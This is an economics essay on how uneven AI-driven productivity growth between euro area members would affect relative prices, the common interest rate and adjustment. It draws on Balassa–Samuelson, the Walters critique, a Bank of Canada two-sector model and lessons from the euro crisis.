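Relative prices would have to change by the full productivity lead only if all the extra gains came in non-tradables. If the gains are split between tradables and non-tradables as in the IMF inputs, even the large gap requires almost no change in relative prices.

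This spread probably fits the large gap worst. A lead that large would come from faster research, new industries or robots, which would mostly raise productivity in tradables, so the true figure could be much nearer the top row. The small gap is harmless to relative prices wherever it arises.

### The case for a floating rate when services improve

A more recent model seems to point the other way. *When to Align and When to Contract* (Kim and Zhang, 2026) examines how two central banks with separate currencies should respond when technology improves in one country. After gains in tradables, both banks should make the same change to interest rates, so the exchange rate can stay fixed. After gains in non-tradables, they should make opposite changes, and the improving country's currency should depreciate. If AI mostly improves services that people buy locally, that sounds like an argument against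 sharing a currency.

The argument depends on who gets to consume the extra output. People in each country spend half of their tradables budget on goods from the other. With 60 per cent of spending on non-tradables and a common assumption about how people spread spending over time, a 1 per cent gain in one country's tradables should raise consumption by 0.2 per cent in both. A 1 per cent gain in its non-tradables should raise consumption by 0.6 per cent at home and not at all abroad, because non-tradables such as hospital visits can't be exported.

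Prices complicate this, since firms in the model set them one period ahead. Shoppers in the improving country don't yet see lower prices, so they spend too little and their central bank should cut interest rates. The technology reaches the other country one period later. People there expect it and start to spend more before they can produce more, so their central bank should raise rates. In a currency union the two countries share one interest rate, which can't be cut for one and raised for the other.

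The IMF simulation and this model agree that gains in non-tradables lower the real exchange rate of the country that makes them. They differ over tradables. In the Balassa–Samuelson formula, a more productive car industry pays higher wages and pushes up prices at home. In Kim and Zhang's model each country makes its own distinct goods, and when it makes more of them their price falls. Berka and colleagues show that this can cancel the Balassa–Samuelson effect entirely when people in both countries are fully insured against each other's bad luck, as Kim and Zhang also assume. Only non-tradable productivity then matters for the real exchange rate, apart from changes in people's willingness to work:

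q = −n(aN − aN*)

Under this formula, even a productivity lead spread equally over both sectors lowers the fast member's relative prices, by 1.2 per cent for the small gap and about 13 per cent for the large one. The earlier formula gave zero. The actual fall depends on how readily buyers switch between members' goods. They switch fairly easily within a single market, so the fall is probably nearer to zero.

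"Reducing the role of exchange rate adjustment" also refers to different things in the two papers. Cerutti and colleagues describe where real exchange rates stand after ten years, when AI's gains in services have offset the usual appreciation. Kim and Zhang describe the best policy while prices are stuck. Kim and Zhang's question is more relevant to a union, because its members lack the freedom to respond differently in the short run. Cerutti and colleagues' IMF paper helps with the prior question of which sectors AI improves.

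However, the loss that Kim and Zhang identify should be small for AI. The technology they study arrives suddenly and its effects fade, whereas firms will adopt AI over a decade and can reset their prices many times. Change could still be sudden if, for instance, all of one member's hospitals adopted a powerful system in the same year. But Kim and Zhang note that exchange rate flexibility brings limited benefits when shocks to non-tradables are rare.

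### Cheaper imports and lost markets

In the Balassa–Samuelson model, the fast member's exporters raise wages and keep their prices the same, so exporters in the slow member face no new price competition. If wages lag behind productivity, or competition forces exporters to pass the gain on to customers, the fast member's goods become cheaper. Buyers in the slow member then benefit, but producers there who compete with those goods may lose sales.

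*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts both effects into a trade model covering 76 economies. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per head in OECD and G20 countries. For the OECD members in Central and Eastern Europe, productivity gains made abroad account for up to half of the total. The paper also simulates one country not adopting AI while all others do. That country's imports get cheaper, but so do the goods and services that compete with its exports, and it gains little. Countries that specialise in knowledge-intensive services lose the most competitiveness.

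The slow member can gain or lose when the fast member's prices fall, depending on how much their exports compete. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow member has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on goods from the fast member, whose prices fall by 10 per cent. Its people save 2. If it also sells 10 of exports that compete with the fast member's, its firms must cut prices by 10 per cent to keep their customers, and they lose 1. The country gains 1 overall. With 30 of competing exports, its firms lose 3 and the country loses 1 overall.

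Yıldırım's *AI and Trade* applies the same model to Europe and calls the gain from imports passive, since it arrives whatever a country does. Countries gain competitiveness only if they adopt AI at least as fast as their rivals. Ireland, which is very open to trade, gains nearly as much from foreign adoption as from its own, while France gains little from adoption abroad. If the EU as a whole lags behind its trading partners, its share of world income falls by an estimated 2.5 to 4.1 per cent. That figure compares the EU with the rest of the world, and the loss between two members could be larger or smaller. Cyprus, Bulgaria and Croatia, all euro members, are among the countries whose total gains stay below the world average.

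If firms in the slow member do not cut their prices, buyers turn to the fast member, which is the switch in demand from B to A that Mundell started from. The slow member then needs a lower interest rate or a lower relative price, so the productivity gain becomes a reason for a separate currency.

The OECD and IMF models cannot measure how bad this would be because neither includes unemployment. In the OECD model, Filippucci and colleagues hold employment constant, so people who lose their jobs in one industry go straight to work in another. Both models' figures describe incomes after the economy has adjusted, whereas an exchange rate is useful mainly during the adjustment.

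How much business moves between two members depends on what they make. A slow member that sells olive oil and beach holidays to a fast member that sells software gains from the trade, but one whose accountants compete with the fast member's could lose a lot. Similar economies are therefore more at risk from an uneven gain in an industry they share, contrary to the usual idea that similarity makes a good currency union.

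### Whether integration makes members more alike

Industries also move in response to integration. In *Lessons of Massachusetts for EMU*, Krugman (1993) warned that Europe's planned single currency would make its regions more specialised and so more vulnerable, using New England as an example. The region prospered in the 1980s from minicomputers, military equipment and medical technology, and in late 1987 unemployment in Massachusetts was only 2.5 per cent. Then offices switched to personal computers, defence spending fell and the property boom collapsed, and within three years the rate had nearly quadrupled. The state could not devalue, and a budget crisis forced it to tighten its finances during the slump.

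Krugman blamed integration for part of this. A firm might sell 40 units a year to consumers in each of two countries, and more units to other firms in its industry. Shipping costs 1 per unit, and a second plant costs 30 a year to run. A second plant saves 40 in shipping, so the firm builds it. If shipping costs fall to 0.5, the second plant saves only 20, so the firm closes it and supplies both countries from one place. It will choose the place where the rest of the industry already is, because those firms are its customers too. Removing the costs of borders, regulations and currency exchange has the same effect as lowering shipping costs.

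As evidence, Krugman compared the mix of manufacturing jobs across large areas. His index is 0 for two places with the same mix of industries and 2 for two with no industry in common. It averaged 0.25 between the four main regions of the United States in 1977 and 0.17 between France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in 1985. The American regions, which had fewer barriers between them, were less alike than the European countries. Krugman and Venables (1993), in *Integration, Specialization, and Adjustment*, add that industries clustered in one place in the United States often had four or more major centres in Europe.

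Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose replied in *The Endogeneity of the Optimum Currency Area Criteria* (1998). They found, in thirty years of data for twenty industrial countries, that those that traded more with each other had more similar business cycles. Much of the trade between rich countries is in the same kinds of goods, such as French cars for German ones, so a fall in demand for cars hits both. Joining a currency union also increases trade, so a country may fail the tests for membership before it joins and pass them afterwards.

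Both effects appear in Kenen's formula from the two-region example, where a switch in demand of *u* changes income by *u* / (*s* + *t* + 2*m*). More trade raises *m*, the share of income spent on the other place's goods. If *m* goes from 0.3 to 0.5, a switch of 5 reduces income by 3.3 instead of 4.5, because more of the lost spending would have gone abroad anyway. Specialisation raises *u*. If it raised *u* from 5 to 8, the loss would be 5.3, which is more than the original 4.5 despite the extra trade. Melitz (2004), in *Risk sharing and EMU*, points out that similar business cycles, though helpful to a currency union, could be a sign of imperfect capital markets, since people who can share risks more easily can take the risk of specialising.

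AI seems to fit both accounts, one in how it is used and the other in how it is produced. Firms in every member use much the same models for much the same tasks, which looks more like a shock that hits every member, as Frankel and Rose would expect. But AI production is concentrated, much as minicomputer production was in New England.

Over a longer period, Krugman's mechanism could also reach European users. Language and national rules have kept much of Europe's trade in legal, financial and professional services local, and AI can translate and help firms comply with foreign law. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025), economists writing for the World Trade Organization, expect AI to lower trade costs and boost trade considerably. If a Lisbon company can use an Amsterdam law firm as easily as a local one, legal work may gather in Amsterdam, though no one has yet shown that this is happening.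 Office work can also move away from clusters, since people can do it from anywhere. But Krugman's example suggests that lower trade costs tend to favour concentration as long as firms still gain from being near each other.

### Temporary leads, level gaps and growth gaps

How long a productivity lead lasts matters as much as where it arises. In a simple example, two members are of equal size, the central bank keeps their average inflation at 2 per cent, and all of the extra gains come in tradables, the case that moves prices most.

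If the lead is temporary, the fast member pulls ahead for five years and the slow one catches up over the next five, so relative prices have to rise and then come back down. For the small gap, inflation would be 2.3 per cent in one member and 1.7 per cent in the other. For the large gap, it would be 5.6 and −1.6 per cent. In both cases, the members would swap inflation rates after five years. An exchange rate would be most useful here, since it could move and then return while wages and prices stayed where they were. Fortunately, the larger lead is unlikely to vanish in five years.

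**A permanent level gap.** The fast member's lead grows for ten years and then stays the same size, so relative prices need to change only once. In the large case, inflation would be 3.8 per cent in the fast member and 0.2 per cent in the slow one for a decade, and 2 per cent in both after that. During that decade, even a mild recession could make prices fall in the slow member. In the small case, the figures are about 2.15 and 1.85 per cent, a difference few people would notice.

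**A permanent growth gap.** The fast member keeps pulling ahead at the same pace. If its gains stay in tradables, inflation remains at 3.8 per cent in the fast member and 0.2 per cent in the slow one, where a single bad year could bring deflation. If the gains are spread evenly across both sectors, and tradables sell at one price throughout the union, inflation can be 2 per cent in both members indefinitely. In that case, after thirty years of the large gap, the fast member would be twice as rich as the slow one, and neither would have needed a change in relative prices.

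## One interest rate for economies growing at different speeds

If AI raises productivity about equally in every sector of the faster-growing member, its relative prices may hardly need to change. It may still need a different interest rate from the slower-growing member, because the right rate depends on how much people want to spend and invest while the gains arrive, and that can differ between the two.

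### What AI does to the natural rate

Economists usually judge whether an interest rate suits an economy by comparing it with the natural rate, the real (inflation-adjusted) rate at which saving and investment balance at full employment. If the actual real rate is lower, people try to buy more than the economy can produce, and inflation rises. If it is higher, demand falls short and firms lay people off. Economists can only estimate the natural rate, because it can't be observed directly. According to Lane, ECB estimates for the euro area in early 2026 ranged from 1.75 to 2.50 per cent including inflation, or roughly −0.25 to 0.5 per cent in real terms. They had barely changed since 2024.

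In a March 2026 speech, Lane gave reasons why AI could raise or lower the natural rate of interest. It rises if firms borrow to invest in AI, and if households that expect higher incomes spend some of the money early. It falls if people save more because they fear for their jobs, or if most of the gains go to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income. It also falls if investors move their money to the United States and China while Europe licenses its AI from abroad and invests little at home. In *AI and monetary policy* (July 2026), Lane still considered the net effect uncertain.

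Lane discussed Europe as a whole, but the same forces can differ between members. One member may be building data centres while firms in another only pay for AI subscriptions, and savers there may invest in the first.

In the simplest growth models, each extra point of expected growth raises the natural rate by about one point, because people who expect to be richer want to spend now and will wait only if the rate is higher. In the small-gap case, AI adds 0.4 per cent a year to income in the fast member and 0.2 in the slow one, so their natural rates would differ by roughly 0.2 points. In the large-gap case, it adds 3.4 and 1.0 per cent, so the difference would be roughly 2.4 points. These gaps are probably upper limits, since savers in the slow member can lend to the fast one, which brings the two rates closer.

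How long the difference lasts depends on how AI spreads. Lane expects the natural rate to fall back eventually if AI raises productivity once and the gains then level off. If AI speeds up innovation itself, the rate stays higher permanently, and a difference between members would also last.

### A rule applied to two members

Central banks do not follow a formula, but the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, is a common approximation of what they do:

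policy rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose the natural rate is 2.0 per cent in the fast member and 0.5 per cent in the slow one, inflation is 2 per cent in both, and neither has an output gap. If each had its own central bank, the policy rate would be 4.0 per cent in the fast member and 2.5 per cent in the slow one.

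In a currency union, the central bank applies the rule to GDP-weighted averages, as in the model in *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a paper on the effects of adopting the euro. If the two members are the same size, the common rate is 3.25 per cent, which is 0.75 points too low for the fast member and 0.75 too high for the slow one. If the fast member makes up 80 per cent of the union's GDP, the common rate is 3.7 per cent, 0.3 points too low for the fast member and 1.2 too high for the slow one.

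*The Inflation of Resetting Workers* (2026) derives, for a different source of divergence, that the best common interest rate is the weighted average of the members' own best rates, and that the harm from sharing one rate is proportional to the variance of those best rates. Doubling the distance between members' best rates therefore quadruples the harm. By the growth calculation above, the common rate would miss each member's best rate by 0.1 points in the small-gap case and by 1.2 points in the large-gap case. On this measure, the large gap would do nearly 150 times as much harm as the small gap, whose harm is negligible.

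### The Walters critique

Alan Walters, an economic adviser to Margaret Thatcher, argued in the 1980s that a common interest rate in the European Monetary System would push countries' inflation rates further apart. Miller and Sutherland (1990), in *The 'Walters Critique' of the EMS*, quote his example, in which Italy has 7 per cent inflation, Germany has 2 per cent, and both have an interest rate of 5 per cent. The real rate is then −2 per cent in Italy and 3 per cent in Germany. Borrowing is cheap in the country that is already overheating, so its inflation rises further, while German inflation falls.

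The same thing can happen in the Taylor-rule example. At a common rate of 3.25 per cent, the fast member starts to overheat. Suppose its inflation rises to 2.5 per cent while the slow member's falls to 1.5. The average is still 2 per cent, so the central bank leaves its rate unchanged. The fast member now needs a policy rate of 4.75 per cent and the slow one 1.75, so the gap between the common rate and the rate each member needs has doubled to 1.5 percentage points.

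But higher inflation also makes the fast member's goods more expensive, and its firms lose customers to the slow member. This effect builds up, because the price difference grows every year in which inflation differs. A small calculation shows how the two forces play out. Assume, for illustration, that:

- Borrowers expect last year's inflation to continue.
- Each point by which the real rate is below the natural rate adds 1 per cent to demand.
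- Wage setters expect 2 per cent inflation every year, and each per cent of excess demand adds half a point to that.
- Each per cent by which the fast member's prices exceed the slow member's takes 0.25 per cent off demand for its goods, or 0.1 per cent if the two trade little with each other.

The slow member's shortfall is as large as the fast member's excess, so the common rate stays at 3.25 per cent throughout.

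| Excess demand in the fast member | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trade links | 0.75% | 0.94% | 0.80% | 0.53% | 0.06% | −0.10% |
| Weak trade links | 0.75% | 1.05% | 1.10% | 1.01% | 0.71% | 0.42% |

Walters is right about the first few years, when the boom feeds itself, but after that the loss of competitiveness outweighs this effect. With strong trade links the boom ends within about six years, once the fast member's prices are about 3 per cent higher than the slow member's. With weak links it lasts much longer. The price gap scales with the miss, so with strong links it would peak at about 0.1 per cent in the small-gap case and 1.5 per cent in the large-gap case.

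Miller and Sutherland reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which wage contracts overlap and depend on what workers and firms expect. They found that inflation diverges at first only if wage setters and financial markets disagree about whether the exchange rate will hold. If both expect it to hold, wage settlements fall at once and real interest rates don't change. If both doubt it equally, lenders demand higher interest from the country with high inflation, which again leaves its real rate unchanged. If lenders trust the fixed exchange rate but wage setters don't, that country's real rate falls when it should rise. Even then, its loss of competitiveness lowers inflation over time.

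Inside a currency union, lenders normally see no exchange rate risk, so the strength of the spiral depends heavily on wage setters. If unions and employers in the fast member expect the ECB to keep average inflation at 2 per cent and agree only to pay rises that local productivity justifies, the spiral is weak. In the calculation above, they expect 2 per cent inflation every year. If they extrapolate from recent pay rises instead, the boom is stronger and the later slump deeper.

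*Market Adjustment* (2006), a European Commission study of the euro's early years, reports that expected real interest rates differed less between members than actual real rates did, especially over long horizons. Someone taking out a twenty-year mortgage should consider inflation over the next twenty years rather than last year's. The Walters effect is therefore weaker than current inflation differences suggest, but only if borrowers think that far ahead. *The eurozone's real interest rate problem* (Odendahl, 2014), written after the credit boom that ended in 2008, concluded that real rates had diverged in the wrong direction and amplified booms and busts.

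### Two sectors and one interest rate

So far the fast member has needed the higher rate, but a Bank of Canada model suggests the opposite. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models one country with two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. The adopting sector has 30 per cent of the workers and receives 30 per cent of spending. Neither workers nor machines can move between sectors. Prices adjust only partly at first, and wages cannot fall. The interest rate starts at about 4.2 per cent, with everyone employed.

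Brault and colleagues compare two kinds of AI:

- **Augmentation** makes workers more productive in the tasks they already do. In the model, their productivity rises by 3 per cent.
- **Automation** hands tasks from workers to machines. The share of tasks that machines can do rises from 30 to 34 per cent.

They chose the sizes so that, at full employment, both raise the sector's output by the same amount, about 2 per cent.

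Even augmentation causes job losses. Workers do 70 per cent of the tasks, so a 3 per cent gain in their productivity cuts costs by about 2 per cent. If firms lowered prices by the full 2 per cent, they would sell 2 per cent more and need as many workers as before. But prices are sticky, and if firms lower them by only 1 per cent, they sell only 1 per cent more and need fewer workers. Since wages cannot fall, the surplus workers become unemployed.

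Automation is worse for employment because firms need fewer workers to produce the same output. Every firm in the sector also wants more machines at once, and the number of machines is fixed, so the cost of using them rises. Firms pass on part of this cost in higher prices, sell less, and lay off more people.

The central bank can get these workers back into jobs by cutting its rate, which makes people spend more. But it cannot direct the extra spending to the sector that needs it, and 70 per cent goes to the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so prices rise. Restoring full employment requires a cut of 1.48 points under augmentation, to 2.68 per cent, and 3.34 points under automation, to 0.83 per cent. By the model's equations, these cuts raise both spending and the other sector's prices by 1.4 and 3.3 per cent respectively.

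Average inflation can hide the gap between the interest rates the two sectors need. Under augmentation, prices fall in the adopting sector and rise in the other. If the adopting sector grows to 70 per cent of the economy, average inflation is roughly zero at full employment, although the gap is as large as before. Under automation, prices rise in both sectors, so the central bank can at least see that something is wrong.

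### Members in place of sectors

Brault and colleagues do not discuss currency unions, so applying their work to one is an inference. If the fast member takes the place of the adopting sector and the slow member takes the place of the other, the central bank again has one rate for two labour markets, but now the fast member needs the lower rate. A rate that suits the slow member leaves people unemployed in the fast one.

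The model's assumption that workers stay put fits countries better than sectors, because an accountant in Lyon can look for work in a nearby hospital more easily than in Vienna. Its assumption that one household receives all the income and spends it across both sectors fits countries worse. Under that assumption, laid-off workers' losses don't reduce demand in their own sector more than elsewhere. In a real member, laid-off clerks spend less in local shops, which would increase the rate cut the member needs, but those who gain from AI also spend much of their money at home, which would reduce it.

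In the model, the size of the adopting sector does not change the difference between the interest rates the two sectors need, but it does change the effect on average unemployment. If AI raised unemployment by 5 points in a member with 2 per cent of the union's workforce, the union's average would rise by 0.1 points, and the ECB would have little reason to react.

The model also leaves out the forces that would justify a higher rate. The stock of machines is fixed, so AI cannot set off an investment boom, and Brault and colleagues hold future spending at its old level, so people don't spend more today in expectation of being richer. The two effects can therefore be added, very roughly. The model's shock immediately raises output in the adopting sector by about 2 per cent. The fast member's lead grows by about 0.2 per cent a year in the small-gap case, which is about a tenth of the model's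 shock, and by about 2.4 per cent a year in the large-gap case, which is slightly more than the whole shock.

| Change in the rate the fast member needs, relative to the slow member's | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faster expected growth | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Job losses, if AI augments | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Job losses, if AI automates | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| Net effect with augmentation | +0.1 | +0.7 |
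| Net effect with automation | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The figures are in percentage points. The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that the model's effects scale proportionally and that each year's job losses end before the next year's begin. The sign of the result is more interesting than its size. With augmentation, the effect of faster growth dominates and the fast member needs a slightly higher rate than the slow one, while with automation it needs a lower one. A central bank that knows one member is far ahead in AI therefore can't tell which member its rate is hurting unless it also knows how AI is affecting jobs there.

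The evidence so far is inconclusive. Lane found little sign that AI has had a substantial effect on employment in the euro area. Firms that used AI intensively were adding jobs, mainly those using it for research and development, but very large companies named AI as one of the main reasons for their weak hiring plans. An investment boom in one member is also not yet much of a risk, because digital investment is still far below American levels.

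### How much harm one rate does

The same error in the interest rate can do more damage in one member than in another. Boehnert, de Ferra and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy in Currency Unions with Unequal Countries*, studied how output in euro members responded when the ECB unexpectedly tightened policy. After five quarters, output was 1.2 per cent lower in members where people spend little of their budget on services, but only 0.5 per cent lower where they spend a lot on them.

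Boehnert and colleagues explain this through inequality. Richer households spend more on services, so countries with more unequal incomes tend to have larger service shares. In their model, richer households also earn more of their income from services. When the ECB tightens, richer households lose the most income, but they can draw on their savings. Poorer households, who would have to cut their spending, lose less. If the slow member has the smaller service share, a rate that is too high for it will sharply reduce its output, while the same rate, too low for the fast member, will cause only a mild boom there.

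*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) finds moderate differences in how the common monetary policy affects individual members. Prices in Germany, for example, respond more strongly than average, and prices in southern Europe generally respond less. The paper concludes that these differences are not a major concern for the ECB. This is reassuring evidence that the policy works everywhere, but it does not show that one interest rate suits every member, because two members can respond identically to a rate that is right for only one of them.

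The ECB could also change how it weights members' inflation rates. In the model in Benigno's *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Currency Area*, the best policy for two regions with equally sticky prices is to target their average inflation, weighted by size. If prices are stickier in one region, that average is no longer the best target. The ECB could therefore give more weight to a member where prices adjust slowly, though it would have to explain to the others why their inflation counts for less.

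Another reply is that prices and workers are less stuck than the Bank of Canada model assumes. Brault and colleagues tested this by relaxing one assumption at a time:

| Rate cut needed for full employment, in points | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Workers move freely between sectors | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Machines move freely between sectors | 1.06 | 4.09 |
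| Prices adjust at once | 0 | 5.99 |

In the model, free movement of workers removes more than two-thirds of the problem under both augmentation and automation, but workers are what moves least within the euro area. Capital moves easily between members, which makes automation harder to handle because machines leave the unaffected sector and costs there rise. Faster price adjustment solves the problem completely under augmentation but makes it much worse under automation, because the prices that adjust are rising. The common view that flexible prices make a currency union safer therefore holds only for augmentation.

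Member governments can also act themselves. Brault and colleagues recommend retraining and subsidies for workers who change jobs, and warn that a central bank that props up employment in a shrinking occupation can delay a move workers will have to make anyway. When the common rate is too low for its economy, a national government can limit mortgage lending or raise taxes to reduce demand. When the rate is too high, it can cut taxes or spend more. It would have almost nothing to offset in the small-gap case, but in the large-gap case a slow member facing a rate 1.2 points too high would have to support demand for up to ten years, mostly with borrowed money.

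## What the euro crisis shows

The euro area has already been through one long divergence between its members' economies. From 1999 to 2008, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain borrowed heavily from other members, and their prices rose faster than the euro area average. Then the lending stopped, and by the summer of 2012 investors doubted that the euro would survive. Economists still argue about why the crisis was so deep. Their answers matter for AI because they disagree about which part of a currency union fails when its members' economies diverge.

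### Cheap money before 2008

In the early 1990s Italy, Spain and Portugal paid far higher interest than Germany because investors wanted compensation for the risk of devaluation. The gap disappeared as the single currency approached. Within a decade, Italy's borrowing cost fell from 13 to 3 per cent and Germany's from 7 to 3, according to VoxEU's *The Eurozone crisis* (2015), edited by Richard Baldwin and Francesco Giavazzi.

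Banks in Germany, France, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands then increased their lending to the four countries from 204 billion euros at the end of 1999 to 1,212 billion ten years later. The euro area as a whole borrowed very little from outside, so deficits in some members matched surpluses in others. Most economists took this as a good sign, because money should move from rich countries to poorer ones, where it can earn more. Giavazzi and Olivier Blanchard had made that argument in 2002.

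A country's current account is roughly what it earns abroad minus what it spends there, so a country with a deficit is borrowing from foreigners. Baldwin and Giavazzi's figures show how far members had moved apart by the eve of the crisis:

| | Current account, total 1999–2007 | Government budget, total 1999–2007 | Public debt, 2008 | Bank assets, 2008 | Inflation relative to average, total 1999–2007 |
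|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | −96% | −36% | 72% | 262% | +7.5 |
| Greece | −84% | −47% | 109% | 173% | +9.9 |
| Spain | −60% | +2% | 39% | 296% | +9.2 |
| Ireland | −21% | +14% | 43% | 783% | +11.6 |
| Italy | −8% | −26% | 102% | 235% | +1.8 |
| Netherlands | +48% | −5% | 55% | 375% | +2.8 |
| Germany | +27% | −19% | 65% | 316% | −4.8 |

The percentages are shares of each country's GDP, and the last column is in percentage points. Portugal borrowed nearly a year's national income from abroad in nine years. Beck and Peydró, in *The Eurozone Crisis*, attribute the countries' troubles to government debt in Greece, property lending in Ireland and Spain, and the external deficit itself in Portugal.

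Much of the money went into housing and government spending. Unlike an export factory, a block of flats built for local buyers doesn't bring in export income to repay the loan. The building boom also pushed up wages, and exporters had to match them to keep their staff. Between 2000 and 2008, unit labour costs rose by roughly a quarter to a third in the four countries and hardly at all in Germany.

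Wages in southern Europe rose without the productivity gain in tradables that would justify higher prices under the Balassa–Samuelson formula. Spain's prices rose 14 points more than Germany's over the nine years, or about 1.6 points a year. A gap that size is easy to overlook in any one year, but undoing the total takes seven years if Spain's inflation is two points below Germany's.

### Capital for the wrong firms

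Cheap capital should have helped poorer members catch up, yet productivity grew more slowly in the south than elsewhere. *Capital Allocation and Productivity in South Europe* (Gopinath, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues, 2017) investigates why, using the accounts of Spanish manufacturing firms from 1999 to 2012. The data cover about three-quarters of the sector's output.

Researchers estimated how much extra revenue each firm would earn from one more euro of capital. If capital goes where it is most useful, this return is about the same everywhere, because a firm with a higher return attracts money until its return falls. In Spain, the gaps between the returns of firms in the same narrow industry widened up to 2007, and widened faster after 2008. The gaps in returns to extra labour showed no such trend. The problem was therefore specific to how firms got capital, since a problem such as growing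 market power would have affected both.

An example shows how cheap credit can do this. Suppose interest rates fall from 10 to 5 per cent. A large, old firm earns 10 per cent on its last euro of capital, and its return drops by one point for every 20 euros it adds. It borrows 100 euros, until its return falls to 5 per cent, and earns an average of 7.5 per cent on the new money. A small, more productive firm earns 15 per cent on its last euro and would earn an average of 12.5 per cent on the same loan, but the bank turns it down because it has little wealth of its own. The country therefore gets 7.5 euros a year from the 100 it borrowed, when it could have had 12.5. Output still rises, but by less than the extra capital should have produced, and this appears in the statistics as lower TFP.

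Gopinath and colleagues built a model along these lines, in which larger firms can borrow more relative to their capital, and fed in the fall in real interest rates after 1994. Between 1999 and 2007, they measured a TFP loss of 3.1 points relative to an efficient allocation among firms that were in the data throughout. The model produces 2.3 points, about three-quarters of that loss. Including firms that opened or closed, the measured loss was about 7 points. By 2012 the loss had reached 7 points for the continuing firms and 12 points for all firms. Even the smallest of these losses is larger than the fast member's lead in the small-gap case, though it covers only manufacturing.

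Two further findings support this account. Among Spanish firms that started with equal productivity and capital, those with more wealth of their own expanded more. Returns did not diverge among larger firms, which could borrow freely. Trends in Italy and Portugal were similar to Spain's, while those in Germany, France and Norway were not.

The size of the loss is less certain, because it depends on how easily customers switch between firms' products. If they switch more easily than Gopinath and colleagues assume in their main estimate, the loss up to 2007 is 4 to 10 points instead of 3 to 7. The model also explains the boom better than the bust, when firms' prospects became more uncertain and capital was leaving. The data leave out construction, where much of the money went. Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro have suggested that the boom drew workers and capital away from export industries,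 where most productivity growth takes place. Both effects could have occurred.

### From the sudden stop to Draghi's pledge

The lending continued until the global financial crisis. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors began to demand interest rates two or three percentage points higher on Greek, Irish, Italian and Portuguese bonds than on German ones. This difference, the spread, had been close to zero for years. It narrowed again in 2009, but that October a new Greek government revealed that the budget deficit was 12.5 per cent of GDP, twice the figure its predecessor had reported. In May 2010 Greece could no longer afford to borrow from investors and took emergency loans from other euro governments and the IMF.

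Investors then asked which other countries depended on foreign lenders. Portugal was borrowing about 10 per cent of its GDP abroad each year. When that lending stops, which economists call a sudden stop, a country has to cut its spending by the same amount unless someone else lends. ECB loans to southern banks replaced part of the private money, so the four countries had years rather than weeks to adjust.

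Ireland shows how bank losses can overwhelm a government's finances. Irish public debt was only 24 per cent of GDP in 2007, but the banks' assets were worth seven times GDP, so a loss of 5 per cent on those assets would equal 35 per cent of GDP. After rescuing the banks, the government itself needed a rescue in November 2010. By 2012 its debt was about 120 per cent of GDP.

Trouble can also spread from a government to its banks, which usually hold many of its bonds. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, including 10 in its own government's bonds. If the bonds lose 40 per cent of their value, the loss wipes out the bank's capital. The bank stops lending, the economy shrinks, and tax revenue falls, which pushes bond prices down further. The VoxEU summary calls this by its common name, the "doom loop". Banks are more fragile than governments in this loop because a typical euro area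 bank has to renew perhaps a tenth of its debt every day, while a typical government renews that share in a year.

Portugal accepted a rescue in May 2011, when Greek bonds yielded 16 per cent. In July euro area leaders agreed in principle that private holders of Greek debt would have to accept a loss, which eventually came to about half the face value. Investors concluded that other governments' bonds might be written down too, and sold Italian, Spanish and Belgian ones. Italy, with debt above 100 per cent of GDP, was too large for other members to rescue as they had rescued Greece.

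Governments were cutting back at the same time. The euro area's combined budget deficit before interest payments fell from about 350 billion euros in 2010 to almost zero in 2014, a tightening of 4 per cent of GDP. Countries that investors had abandoned had little choice, but Germany and others that could still borrow cheaply tightened too, so nobody made up for the lost demand.

On 24 July 2012 Spain's ten-year bonds yielded more than 7.5 per cent, over six percentage points above Germany's. Part of that spread reflected redenomination risk, the risk that a member will leave the union and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency. Two days later the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

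In September the ECB turned the pledge into a programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). It offered to buy a government's bonds from investors, with no limit set in advance, if the government agreed to a reform programme with the euro area's rescue fund. The offer covered bonds with up to three years left to run. Spreads fell steeply over the next two years, although the ECB bought no bonds under OMT.

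### Competitiveness, capital flows or panic

One explanation for the crisis is lost competitiveness. In this account, costs in the south rose too far, its firms lost sales, and without its own currency to devalue it could not quickly become competitive again. The inflation column supports this for the four countries and Germany, but the explanation fits other members badly. Prices in the Netherlands rose faster than average, yet the country had a large surplus. Ireland had the highest inflation in the table but a fairly modest deficit, and Italy was in serious trouble by 2011 although its inflation was close to average.

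The order of events also suggests that rising costs were mostly an effect of the lending, as foreign money paid for building, which raised wages and hurt exporters. But high costs later made it hard for the south to export its way out of the slump, and it had to bring down wages relative to Germany's through years of high unemployment.

Baldwin and Giavazzi's VoxEU summary puts most weight on the capital flows and their reversal. Its best evidence is that the countries that depended on foreign lenders suffered, while none with a current account surplus did. If public debt had been the cause, Belgium and Italy, with debts of about 100 per cent of GDP, should have needed rescues before Spain and Ireland, with about 40 per cent. Belgium looks like an exception because it had surpluses throughout the boom and its interest rates rose in 2011, but it had slipped into deficit in 2008. Ireland is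 harder to explain because its deficit was small, but a current account records only net borrowing, so it missed much of what Irish banks borrowed abroad to lend out again.

Capital flows and a property bust can't fully explain the crisis, because American states have them too. House prices in Nevada fell by more than half after 2006, much as they did in Ireland. But federal agencies dealt with Nevada's failed banks, the state didn't have to pay to rescue them, and nobody wondered whether Nevada would leave the dollar. The damage in Europe was greater because each government had to support its banks alone.

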